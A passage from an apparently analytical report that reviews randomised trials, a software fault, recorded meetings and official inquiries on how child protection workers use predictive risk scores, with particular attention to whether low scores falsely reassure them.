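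This gap is serious because the three may affect workers differently. A green band is an explicit message about a child. A missing flag is ambiguous, since the child may have scored below the threshold, the software may not have found the right record, or nobody may have run it. Workers might trust the green band more because it looks like a finding. Or they might question it more because it gives them something to disagree with, while a missing flag might go unnoticed.

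Researchers already have suitable material, such as Wilkins and Meindl's referrals, which came with a record of what happened next. A new experiment could randomly show each referral with a green band, with a red band, with a system but no flag, or with no system. It could also put one important document, such as Owen's hospital letter, behind a link and record who opens it. This would help to distinguish participants who didn't look at the document from those who looked and discounted it.

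The experiment would need to be fairly large. In the earlier worked example, the tool's benefit disappeared if the share of unflagged harmed children who were investigated fell from 60 to 52.5 per cent. Researchers would need about 680 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size. A small experiment could easily find no significant effect even if the change were large enough to make the tool harmful.

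## Randomised trials in working child protection agencies

In a working agency, researchers can randomly choose which families' scores a social worker sees, then compare outcomes for the children in the two groups. The comparison includes everything the software changes, including any harm to a child whom a worker missed because of a reassuringly low score. Unlike the break-even condition above, a trial doesn't require an estimate of how much workers relax about unflagged children, because the difference between the groups already combines the gain among flagged children with the loss among the others.

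A good overall result can hide a bad one for low-scoring children. If a tool helps workers protect 20 high-scoring children but leads them to miss 10 low-scoring children they would otherwise have protected, the overall result will show only a net gain of 10. It matters whether low-scoring children got less attention, whether more of them came to harm, and whether the trial was large enough to detect these effects. Three American counties have run randomised trials of such tools.

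### A large county in Colorado

The fullest results come from *Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. The February 2026 version covers 4,681 children in referrals to a large Colorado county over 17 months starting in November 2020.

Three or four teams met each weekday morning to go through new referrals. Each team had about five social workers, including a supervisor. They heard the caller's report read aloud, looked up the family's records and talked until they all agreed on what to do. They screened in about 30 per cent of referrals. Some of the other families got a visit or an offer of voluntary help, but many never learned that anyone had reported them.

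After the team had heard the report, one member, usually the supervisor, entered the referral number in the tool. If the family was in the group with scores, the screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the household's highest score most prominently. A chart showed how likely a child with each score was to go into foster care within two years. The chance was under 0.5 per cent for a score of 1, 14 per cent for 15 and 48 per cent for 20. The screen did not show why a score was high or low, and the teams seem to have discussed only the 1-to-20 score.

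The model is a logistic regression fitted to about 500,000 records of children in referrals from 2010 to 2014. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection. Its AUC for predicting foster care is 0.76, where guessing would give 0.5. The model does not use the current allegation, so neither Owen's bruise nor a clear disclosure of sexual abuse would affect his score. The workers' training covered this point, with examples such as a child who had no history but whom state law required them to investigate.

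The trial randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or hidden, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. When scores were hidden, teams opened the same tool, saw no score and continued their work. When scores were available, teams recorded them in at least 73 per cent of cases. Actual use may be higher, because some teams may have looked at a score without recording it.

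Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which avoids the circularity of the Danish tool. They started counting visits 30 days after the referral because an investigation can lead to a medical examination that finds older problems.

| Hospital visits per child | Average without scores | Change with scores | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
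| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency room visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Exposure to drugs or alcohol | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

The last column gives the chance of a difference at least that large if the scores had no effect. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05, and none of the six results is. All six point in the same direction, however, and when Grimon and Mills combined them with equal weights into an index of harm, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

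This is good evidence of a benefit, but it is less firm than the headline 21 per cent fall in injury admissions suggests. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 2 per cent to one of about 39 per cent, and an earlier version of the paper put the fall at 29 per cent. The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial but not the method of combining them, though other methods gave similar results. Much of the benefit may also have gone to a small number of children. The share of children in the worst 1 per cent of the index was about 1.5 per cent without scores and 0.6 per cent with them, a difference of roughly 20 children.

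### How the scores could have helped

The share of children the teams investigated hardly varied with the score in either group, and the overall number of investigations did not rise, so extra investigations of high-scoring children do not explain the result. The law may partly explain why the score made so little difference, because it requires an investigation of some allegations and rules it out for others, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring families were also already known to the agency. In the previous year, it had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the highest score.

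The teams seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Random assignment had made the two groups alike, so if screened-out children did better in one group, the teams had probably picked safer children to screen out in that group. When teams saw the scores, the harm index of screened-out children was 0.06 standard deviations lower, just short of the usual standard of significance. The difference was clearest among children who scored 20 but were not investigated. Their later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams did not see the scores, but only 0.1 above it when they did (*p* = 0.07).

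Investigators, who did not see the scores, found an injury on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 per cent in the group without scores. Investigators can find injuries that no hospital has treated, so this supports the hospital results from a separate source.

The teams' discussion notes suggest how a score that leaves out the allegation could help them judge it. Siblings, other children or custody came up in 63 per cent of the notes when teams had scores and 59 per cent when they did not. Words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate", appeared in 69 per cent of notes with scores and 65 per cent without. *Better Together* interprets this as a shift of attention, in which a team that already had the history summed up could spend more time on what had changed in the family. The differences are small, though, and a note-taker who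 has just written down a score based on history may use the word "history" even if the team gave it no more thought.

The benefits were almost entirely in the harder cases. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations among the roughly half of children whose notes had a question mark or a word such as "unclear", and did not change among the rest. Perhaps the score prompted uncertain teams to look further, which would be the opposite of automation bias.

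### Low-scoring children in Colorado

If low scores had falsely reassured the teams, the teams would have investigated fewer low-scoring children when they could see the scores. Among children in the lower half of the scores who were not recorded as Black, the teams investigated about 27 per cent without scores and 30 per cent with them. This rise could easily be due to chance, but a large fall in investigations is unlikely, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about nine. The teams also appear to have opened more prevention cases for low-scoring children when they could see the scores.

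The result was very different for Black children. Grimon and Mills estimate that without scores, the teams investigated about 69 per cent of Black children in the lower half. With scores, that fell to about 32 per cent, close to the rate for other children. These figures come from the main regression; the paper's text describes an even wider gap in the group without scores. The researchers think the scores corrected excessive investigation, and they may be right, since an investigation is intrusive and the original gap was very large.

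But these are also the children for whom a low score seems to have reduced attention most, and the trial is least able to show whether that was safe. Only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and some of the groups in this comparison may contain as few as 23. At the average rate without scores, 23 children would have about four injury admissions between them, and a doubling to eight could easily be chance. The researchers found no significant increase in harm and acknowledge that they had too little data to detect one. The planned version of the analysis, which used the full range of scores instead of two halves, found a smaller, non-significant fall in investigations.

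The trial provides only a little more evidence about harm to low-scoring children in general. With all 4,681 children and a lenient threshold of *p* below 0.10, it had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a change in injuries as large as the one it found. An analysis of half the children would have about a 48 per cent chance, and less if injuries were rarer among low scorers. The apparent benefits were greatest among children in the top fifth of scores. The trial therefore gives some reassurance that low-scoring children kept their share of investigations, but much less that teams kept choosing the right low-scoring children to investigate.

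### A comparison with the score alone

*Better Together* also estimates what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The county never tried this because the law would not have allowed it. Where this rule and the workers would have agreed about a child, the researchers could use the real outcome. For high-scoring children whom the workers had screened out, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

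The paper assumes that no low-scoring child whom workers had investigated would have been worse off without the investigation. This strongly favours the rule, because it means that a low score never leaves a child in danger. Even so, children did slightly better when workers used the scores than under the rule, unless an investigation helped by an implausibly large amount. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper concludes that workers with the scores would do better than the scores alone. For child harm, a safer conclusion is that the rule did no better, even under an assumption that favoured it.

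The evidence on who would be investigated is firmer because it doesn't depend on an assumption about harm. Following the rule would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic children and children from low-income families than workers did without scores. The researchers saw no sign that the extra investigations would have made those children safer than workers' decisions with the scores did.

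The trial has several limitations. The organisation running the randomisation made errors that overwrote the status of 238 children, whom the researchers excluded, and moved another 80 from the group without scores to the group with them. The main result held up in several checks for the effect of these errors. The hospital records end in June 2022, so follow-up lasted at most about 20 months, and only a few months for children who joined near the end. An earlier draft reported a highly significant narrowing of health gaps between groups of children, but this came from a statistical command that did not work as expected. In the current version the gaps still look narrower, though chance could explain the difference. Rhema Vaithianathan, who co-leads the research programme that includes the study, also led the development of the tool.

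### Douglas County, Colorado

Vaithianathan's centre also helped build an earlier tool for Douglas County, Colorado. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the trial there. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of caseworkers reviewed each referral and recommended either an investigation or no further action.

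Their screen showed a score from 1 to 20 on a dial, beside a chart of how often children with each score went into care within two years. The chance of this was less than 5 per cent for scores below 9 and 35 per cent for a score of 20. The model used 460 items of information from child protection and welfare benefit records. Its developers trained it on data from the Denver area but left out Douglas County itself.

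In the Douglas County trial, chance decided which teams could see scores on a given day, so whether a family's case went to a team with scores could change with each new report. Suppose a family is reported three times, with an even chance each time of going to a team with scores. On average, a family whose first team has no scores will have them at one of the three meetings, and a family whose first team has scores will have them at two. In the larger county's trial, a family would have scores at none of the meetings or at all three. If the scores affect what happens to a child over time, the Douglas County design makes that effect much harder to detect.

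This matters because, as *Better Together* points out, most referrals involve families who have been reported before. The same caseworkers may also have carried habits from days with scores over to days without them, which would make the groups still more alike. The pandemic then disrupted the trial.

Fitzpatrick and her colleagues found that teams spent slightly less time on discussion and that investigation rates changed somewhat. The trial lacked the statistical power to detect effects on children's later outcomes. Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the trial's researchers, describe its effects as unexpectedly modest. Transcripts of some of its meetings suggest that teams rarely changed a decision to match a score.

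The trial therefore doesn't settle whether low scores gave false reassurance. It could not detect a change in outcomes across all the children, so it could not detect one among the smaller group with low scores. The average change in the investigation rate doesn't show whether low scorers got less attention, because a fall in their rate could be offset by a rise among high scorers. Discussions may have been shorter because teams were more efficient or because they looked less carefully.

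### Northampton County, Pennsylvania

The newest trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), studied supervisors in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, who decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. It covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months and randomised whether the supervisor saw a risk score alongside the usual case records.

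When supervisors had scores, more of the children at the highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services. Little changed for lower-risk cases. There were fewer later referrals for maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in decisions or outcomes.

Here the scores seem to have worked as their designers would expect, directing more help to the top of the list without taking much from the rest. The fall in later referrals is also encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries would be. A child in foster care is away from her parents, so they are less likely to be reported over her again, whether or not the placement was necessary. But a family that gets services meets more professionals who might report a concern, which makes the fall more impressive.

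Other agencies have had doubts about referrals as a measure of harm. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), from Allegheny County's human services department, reports that the first version of the county's tool predicted new referrals as well as removals. Later versions dropped referrals because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect. In the larger Colorado trial, the scores had no significant effect on the number of new referrals, but hospital visits linked to harm fell. If the researchers had counted only referrals, they might have concluded that the tool did not make children safer.

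For low-scoring children, "little change" in placements and services is only partly reassuring. A supervisor could have read a low-scoring child's file less carefully without any change in the services the child received. Although referrals fell overall, they could also have risen among low-scoring children if the fall among high-scoring children was larger.

### The size of trial needed

The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how large a trial must be to detect false reassurance directly. The trial would need about 680 harmed but unflagged children in each group to detect the break-even fall from 60 to 52.5 per cent. Only 80 in every 1,000 referrals in the example concern such a child, so the trial would need about 8,500 referrals in each group, or 17,000 in all.

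A trial of Northampton's size would have about 190 of these children in each group. It could reliably detect a fall from 60 per cent to about 46 per cent, but a fall that large would mean the tool was already doing clear harm. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it treats siblings as independent cases, though one decision usually covers them all, and assumes that researchers could identify every harmed child, including those nobody investigated.

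*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used far more data and did find that low-scoring children got less attention. It covered about 130,000 records of children in referrals to a large county in the western United States from 2020 to 2023. The case management system could show the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones, so the researchers could check whether morning and afternoon decisions diverged after the tool was introduced.

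When the score was available, teams screened in modestly fewer low-risk referrals and sent modestly more of the families they screened in to a less intrusive kind of assessment. The researchers found no such effect among higher-risk referrals. The study was not a randomised trial, so the result depends on mornings and afternoons not changing in other ways over the same period. It still shows that low scores can influence decisions even where high scores do not.

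That isn't necessarily bad. Many reports turn out to be unfounded, and agencies want these tools partly to spare families needless investigations. Whether it was safe depends on what happened to the children whose referrals a team screened out that morning but would have screened in that afternoon. If they were all safe, the score worked as the county hoped.

The effects in this county were strongest in the early months and then faded. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that workers' discretion and the agency's routines limited the score's influence. In the larger Colorado trial, the benefit was similar for the first three-quarters of the children to enter but seemed to be absent for the last quarter, possibly because their follow-up was short. A trial that lasts 14 or 17 months can't show whether workers will keep checking their tool after three years, when some may never have screened a referral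 without it.

### Differences between the trials and limits on transfer

The stage of the case may explain much of the difference between Northampton and the larger Colorado county. The Colorado teams were deciding whether to investigate, often within 20 minutes, and the allegation and the law largely determined their decision. A supervisor with an open case has more options, such as adding services, asking for more visits or considering a placement. A score based on history might reasonably influence those choices more than it influences a decision about whether a new allegation meets the legal test.

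The agencies also differed at the outset. The larger Colorado county investigated 30 per cent of its referrals, compared with about half nationally, and its population was 92 per cent white and had above-average incomes. An agency that investigates fewer families may benefit more from choosing them better. But a misleading low score may also do more harm there, because the agency makes fewer seemingly unnecessary visits that could reveal the mistake.

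The design of that county's tool may matter more than the accuracy of its model. The workers knew that the score left out the allegation, so they could not easily treat a low score as an assessment of the call they had just heard. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the tool summarised only past history. Grimon and Mills suggest that giving workers information the algorithm lacked may have helped them to use it well. If they are right, a tool that also uses the new referral could be more accurate but also reassure people more, because nobody could say with confidence what it had left out.

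Working in teams may also have helped. Anyone in a group of five can object that a low score doesn't explain a bruise, whereas Owen's screening worker may have nobody to raise this with. Adding a second person made no difference in Skitka's simulator, but that person was busy with another task, while the members of each Colorado team discussed the same family together. Larger teams appeared to gain somewhat more from the tool, but the differences in harm could have been due to chance.

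The Colorado trial also tested a score that workers could ignore. In Pittsburgh, the agency introduced a protocol that required workers to investigate families above a high-risk threshold. A worker there may reasonably assume that the system will flag any dangerous family, and so read more into a missing flag than a Colorado worker would read into a score of 3. None of the three trials compared a low score with a missing flag. When the Colorado teams saw no score, they knew the trial was the reason.

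Results from one place have also been a poor guide to others. Eiermann's *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* says it is largely uncertain whether earlier findings apply to other settings, because most of the research covered a single area and concerned criminal justice. His own study compared 121 American counties. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, he found smaller gaps between racial groups and no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, but possibly more intervention in poor families.

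The Colorado model drew on linked records from across the state, and 71 per cent of the children in the trial came from families with a history in those records. Many English councils can't link their own records to their neighbours', as with the protection plan for the partner's daughter in Owen's case, so a low score in England would more often mean that the software had found nothing to count. The trials also tested scores, so they give no direct evidence about language models that summarise case notes. In the larger Colorado county, the team heard the whole report before anyone looked at the score, while a worker who reads a summary first may never read the report.

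## Observation of workers using scores

The trials show what happened to families after workers saw a score, but provide much less evidence about what workers did immediately after seeing it, such as whether they reopened the file, disputed the score or moved straight on to the next referral. Detailed evidence on this comes from two American counties. In Allegheny County, a software fault showed workers wrong scores on live cases, and in Douglas County the agency filmed its screening meetings.

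### The Allegheny County fault

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016. Two models scored every child in a referral from 1 to 20, one for the chance of a new referral and the other for the chance of placement away from home. The worker saw only the highest of these scores. If any child's placement score was 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the label's name, the worker could still close the referral if a supervisor approved.

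The county later discovered that some scores were wrong. Some of the database queries that collected the tool's inputs returned 0 instead of the true value, so a family with a long history could look like one with hardly any. Most scores were still right or close to it, but some were much too low and others too high.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. They left out calls the law required the agency to investigate, such as those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals from records covering January 2015 to December 2017.

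Referrals with the same number on the screen had very different chances of being investigated when their true scores differed, so workers were not simply following the number.

| What the worker saw | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A score of 11 to 15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| The mandatory label, whether right or wrong | 66% |
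| The mandatory label, wrongly shown | 57% |

Workers also screened in about 30 per cent of the referrals with the very lowest displayed scores, but only a very small share of the referrals whose true scores were that low. When they investigated a referral whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the agency then provided services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15 per cent of the time for other referrals in that band.

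Nor did workers ignore the tool. Once they had it, they investigated more high-scoring referrals than before and fewer low-scoring ones.

The researchers talked to county staff about why the wrong scores had not misled workers more. They think the main reason is that workers could still use the call itself and the county's data system, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had read it as 0. Workers had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, so they knew how to read the raw records. The researchers asked whether staff hired later would do as well, but could not tell from their data.

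A third possible reason is that the tool showed only a number. If it had also shown the inputs behind the score, workers might have noticed that a family they knew well had no recorded history. But they might equally have trusted the neat list of inputs, stopped opening the original records and made more omission errors. A paragraph from a record-reading tool is much more like that list than like a single number, so the Allegheny result may not carry over to summaries.

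### Doubts about the fault as evidence

The same three researchers studied the fault again in 2022, in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They found that other information about a referral helped predict how wrong its score would be, which means that the errors were not random and the families with wrong scores differed from the rest.

This makes the fault much less like an experiment. Among referrals with the same true score, the odds of investigation were about 1.7 times higher for those whose displayed score was too low. It is hard to see how a low score could cause extra investigations. The researchers attribute the difference to these families being at higher risk in ways the true score did not reflect. Consistent with this, investigations of these families were much more likely to lead to services or a reopened case.

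There is therefore good evidence that workers did not follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence on whether a wrong low score somewhat reassured them. To test that, the researchers would have needed a comparison group of equally risky families with correct scores, which the fault did not produce.

The figures on services don't settle the question either, because the agency could offer services only to families it investigated. If a low score made workers want stronger reasons before investigating, they would investigate only the most alarming of the under-scored referrals, and a large share of those families would need services. The same pattern would appear if workers recognised the wrong scores and ignored them. Workers closed about 40 of every 100 referrals whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, and the data do not show how many of those children needed help.

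One result in the 2022 analysis suggests that a missing flag may have had a small effect. With the true score and the direction of any error held constant, the odds of an investigation were about a fifth lower for referrals that should have had the mandatory label but did not. The researchers add this to the larger, positive figure for under-scored referrals and conclude that workers avoided omission errors. The sum fairly describes what happened to these families overall, but the positive figure probably reflects their higher risk, and the negative one is consistent with slight false reassurance. The researchers' own checks showed that their statistical model did not fit the data well, so neither figure is strong evidence.

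In most of these cases the number on the screen was still not very reassuring. Only about 10 per cent were wrong by more than five points, so a worker who should have seen a 19 with the label would usually have seen a fairly high number without it. The original paper reports that workers investigated the highest-risk families just as often when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. That is impressive, but there can't have been many such cases.

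The figure of 57 per cent for wrongly labelled referrals is also uncertain, because the 2022 analysis found only 41 such referrals. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 72 per cent, so the apparent difference from 66 per cent could easily be chance. The researchers now see a slight tendency towards automation bias here. Workers seemed more likely to investigate when the label was wrong than when it was absent, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services.

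A larger change affected all the families whose true scores did not qualify for the label. Workers investigated 61 per cent of their referrals before the tool and 49 per cent afterwards, while the rate for families whose scores did qualify rose from 65 to 77 per cent. The earlier paper gives a lower overall rate, about 45 per cent, so the two papers evidently count referrals differently. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the county's limited resources for investigations, which makes it a real example of the workload effect calculated earlier.

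The 2022 analysis also bears on the selective adherence seen in one of the Dutch experiments. At every level of risk, workers were more likely to investigate referrals involving a Black child, both before and after the tool was introduced. But they responded to a rise in the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, so the gap did not come from following scores selectively. There were too few wrong scores to tell whether workers corrected them equally often for Black and white children.

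### The tool's later rules

The county has since changed both the model and the rules around it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a tool that now predicts only removal from home within two years. The rule for high scores is still in place. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's explicit approval not to.

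In November 2018 the county added a rule for low scores. When a referral meets its conditions, the screen shows "Low Risk Protocol" and recommends screening it out. At first the rule applied if the highest score was below 10 and every child was over 11. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores of 12 or lower in families with no child aged six or under. These cut-offs come from a note to the paper, whose main text gives slightly different ones.

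For example, a family with one child, aged seven, might have a score of 12. In September 2019, the worker would have seen the score and made up her own mind. Two months later, she would have seen a recommendation to close the referral instead of the score, so a 12 would have looked the same as a 1.

This is a stronger form of reassurance than a low score, because the agency has already decided what counts as low and attached an action to it, instead of leaving the worker to interpret a number. The rule has some safeguards. The worker can investigate without a supervisor's approval, and the rule exempts the youngest children and allegations that the law requires the county to investigate. But the freedom to override helps only if she looks for a reason to use it, and a worker who accepts the recommendation after a quick look has followed the procedure as fully as one who has read everything.

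A screener may not find out if she was wrong. Before the tool arrived, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners did not hear what became of the families they had assessed, except in the very rare cases when a child died or nearly died. The county also had no way to confirm that a screener had looked at the family's data. If screeners still don't hear about outcomes, they have little chance to learn which low-risk recommendations to doubt.

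The available evidence on missed children is mildly reassuring. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a referral as missed if a worker screened it out and a child went into foster care within six months. Among families with scores of 17 or lower, the rate was similar before and after the county introduced the tool. It fell among those with higher scores, probably because of the default to investigate.

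However, the study's referrals end in September 2019, just before the county widened the low-risk rule, so the finding is not evidence about the wider rule. By then the rule had existed for less than a year, and it initially covered only 4 per cent of referrals. The measure also misses any child whose abuse never came to the agency's attention again. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. None of these limitations makes the finding wrong.

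### Recorded meetings in Douglas County

The Allegheny data show workers' decisions but not their conversations with each other. Transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, fill some of that gap. The agency filmed 52 meetings during its randomised trial, and Eiermann and colleagues had usable recordings of 41. These covered 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams who could see a score.

Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral. They went through the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed what to do. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, and were supposed to take it into account in their final decision.

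Teams found mid-range scores of little use. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another team was indifferent to an 8. Yet fewer than 5 per cent of children with an 8 went into care within two years, so the score indicated that the family was at fairly low risk. The team seems to have judged the 8 by its position on the scale of 1 to 20. The researchers found no team that discussed the chart of percentages beside the score.

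Teams paid much more attention to scores that surprised them, though mostly to work out why the tool was wrong. They argued that it put too much weight on the past, reacted too strongly to things like alcohol, or lacked facts they had. One team screened out a referral with a score of 19 on the grounds that the concerns were old and the agency had already looked into them.

Similar reasoning led some workers to discount low scores. In one family, a divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking, and a caseworker dismissed the low score because the tool could not "catch" such recent trouble. The caseworker was right, because the model did not use the new report. In another discussion, staff understood that a low score can mean an empty record, and guessed that a family had scored 1 because it had no history.

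However, their understanding of the tool was patchy. The caseworker who discounted the low score thought the tool had counted a drink-driving charge, but it did not use parents' criminal records. All the caseworkers had received three hours of training, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two referrals in which a score changed the decision, and both scores were high. In the first, a team planned to close an unclear report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, one member urged the others to reconsider some cuts that might have had an innocent cause. In the second, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. A score of 20 made one caseworker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling the open case. The researchers describe no case in which a low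 score persuaded a team to drop an investigation.

They also found no significant link between scores and decisions. This fits the transcripts but is weak evidence on its own. The published figures are consistent with the odds of investigation being roughly 60 per cent lower or 80 per cent higher when the score is ten points higher.

Social workers in the Danish trial changed their ratings in about a fifth of cases, far more often than Douglas County teams changed their decisions. But the Danish workers could move a rating from 4 to 6 without changing what happened to the family. A Douglas County team had only two options and had just chosen one after discussing the case.

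### Scores that agreed with the team

When the score matched what a team had already decided, nobody questioned it. Teams said that a low score after a decision to close "makes sense" or "sounds about right", and moved on to the next referral. One caseworker said that if the score supported the decision, "you're good". Workers who could list the tool's faults when its score differed from their judgement did not mention those faults when it matched.

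This is not clearly false reassurance. The team had decided to close the referral before it saw the score, and a team without the tool would have closed it too. If the child was in danger, the mistake was the team's own. Going by the transcripts, agreement between a team and the score did not cause any wrong decision, and it would be unfair to count every unquestioned low score as an error.

But concern can fall without a change in the decision. A team may have closed a referral with some unease, and one member may be about to ask whether anyone has spoken to the school. A score of 2 might stop her. The transcripts would then show that the team decided to close, saw a low score and moved on, but they would not show her doubt. The researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often teams reopened a discussion after deciding to close, with and without a score. The two changed decisions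 show that a high score could restart a discussion, so a low one might end it early.

Agreement with the score also seems to have given these teams more confidence than it should have. The score came largely from the family's history, which the team had spent its first three minutes reading. If the record is thin, the same missing information could lead to both a low risk score and the team's judgement that the child is safe.

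When a worker decides to close a referral, the absence of a flag may add little information, as in the illustrative council. Without the tool, the council investigates 60 of its 100 harmed children. Suppose it closes 600 of its 1,000 referrals, including the other 40 harmed children, so a child in a closed referral has a 6.7 per cent chance of harm. Suppose also that the tool mostly flags children the council would have investigated anyway, and flags only eight of the 600, three of whom come to harm. The remaining 592 include 37 harmed children, or 6.25 per cent. The chance of harm in a closed referral is therefore less than half a percentage point lower when the tool has not flagged the child.

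If workers examine a score only when it surprises them, they can catch some of the tool's mistakes and, occasionally, some of their own, but they can't catch a mistake that they and the tool have both made. In those cases, a child at risk has a low score and a closed referral, and nobody in these meetings would have commented on it.

A few referrals in the transcripts had no score because they arrived after 5 pm and the tool ran only once a day, at the close of business. Teams speculated about what the score would have been rather than taking the blank as a good sign. But they knew why the score was missing, whereas a worker who sees no alert often does not know the reason there is none.

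### Pressure to agree

A worker may follow a score because she fears the consequences of departing from it. In one Douglas County meeting, a team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision to close a referral "because of the score". Eiermann and colleagues found little other sign of such pressure, and no organised resistance to the tool. The need for a supervisor's approval put more formal pressure on workers in Allegheny County, but they still closed about a third of the referrals with the mandatory label.

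Workers in both counties faced more pressure to investigate than to close referrals. A worker who closes a referral with a score of 20 can expect hard questions if the child is later hurt. If she investigates a child with a score of 2, the likely harm is an unnecessary visit. This imbalance gives some protection against false reassurance while it lasts. Allegheny County's low-risk rule weakens that protection, because a worker who investigates against the recommendation now has to justify the visit, at least to herself, while one who closes the referral can cite the rule.

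Interviews might show how workers feel about this, but there are few to draw on. When Eiermann and colleagues reviewed the research on child protection, they singled out only one earlier study of how workers used the scores. In that 2022 study, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues interviewed caseworkers about scores and racial disparities. Interviews after the event are useful for learning what workers think of a tool and when they felt pressed to follow it. They are much less useful for detecting omission errors, because a worker who never opened a letter can't describe what was in it.

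The caseworkers in the film may have been more careful because they knew researchers would study the recordings, although they didn't know what questions the researchers would ask. The meetings, like the decisions in the Allegheny study, also took place soon after the tool arrived. Both studies therefore describe staff who had recently done the same work without a score, which a screener who joined Allegheny County in 2017 has never done.

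## Failures and inquiries in child protection, welfare and policing

The caseworkers in Allegheny and Douglas counties were handling ordinary referrals, and researchers rarely learned whether a particular child later came to harm. Official inquiries and newspaper investigations start from a known harm and work back to what officials did with the software. Some inquiries can also compel witnesses and documents, which researchers can't. But a correct low score, or a flag that sent a worker to a child in time, doesn't lead to an inquiry. Inquiries and investigations can therefore show how a failure came about, but not how often failures happen or whether officials would have done better without the software.

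### Illinois and Rapid Safety Feedback

The Rapid Safety Feedback software looked for similarities between children in current cases and children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. Its supplier, the non-profit Eckerd Connects, and a commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, ran it on the files of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services (DCFS). After an allegation to the department's hotline, the software scored children's risk of harm over the next two years, according to Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017). Scores ran from 1 to 100.

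The department's screens presented these scores as probabilities. The Chicago Tribune found 4,100 children with a "90 percent or greater probability of death or injury", according to The Chronicle of Social Change's *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*. The Tribune also reported that the alerts alarmed and overwhelmed caseworkers. Eckerd Connects replied that 4,100 was less than 3 per cent of the more than 150,000 cases it had analysed. But if the probabilities had been right, about 3,700 of those children would have died or suffered a serious injury within two years. The supplier later said that a score showed only how closely a child matched the historical cases, and that the wording on the department's portal was confusing.

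The Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General's *Report to the Governor and the General Assembly* (2018) gives the clearest account of what the department did with the warnings. DCFS paid private agencies to support "intact" families, whose children stay at home while the agency works with the parents. The department warned these agencies that between 20 and 30 per cent of the families it sent them had a 90 per cent "probability" of a child's death or serious injury. The agencies' contracts did not let them refuse a case. The department offered no extra money, no smaller caseloads and no automatic referral to court, and after the first month the contract provided for only one visit a month. At some agencies the average worker had 18 families, of which four or five might have had this warning.

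Several children died without the tool having rated them high risk. Two of them, Semaj Crosby and Itachi Boyle, were under two years old. Searchers found Semaj, aged 17 months, dead under a couch in 2017. According to the Illinois DCFS Office of the Inspector General, her family and household had been investigated at least ten times in the year before her death. The family's support worker had at least 18 open cases, although the contract allowed more than ten only for short periods. An investigator visited on the day the family reported Semaj missing, and the support worker had visited the day before.

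The software failed badly here, but the published accounts do not show that anyone relaxed because Semaj lacked a high score. The department already knew the family well, and two workers had visited the home within about a day. A correct score might have changed little, because high scores brought little extra help.

The missing scores had some ordinary causes. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the Tribune found many data-entry errors in two of the cases in which children died. The program also failed to link investigations of many children to investigations of their siblings or other adults in the home, the same kind of gap that hid the partner's history in Owen's case.

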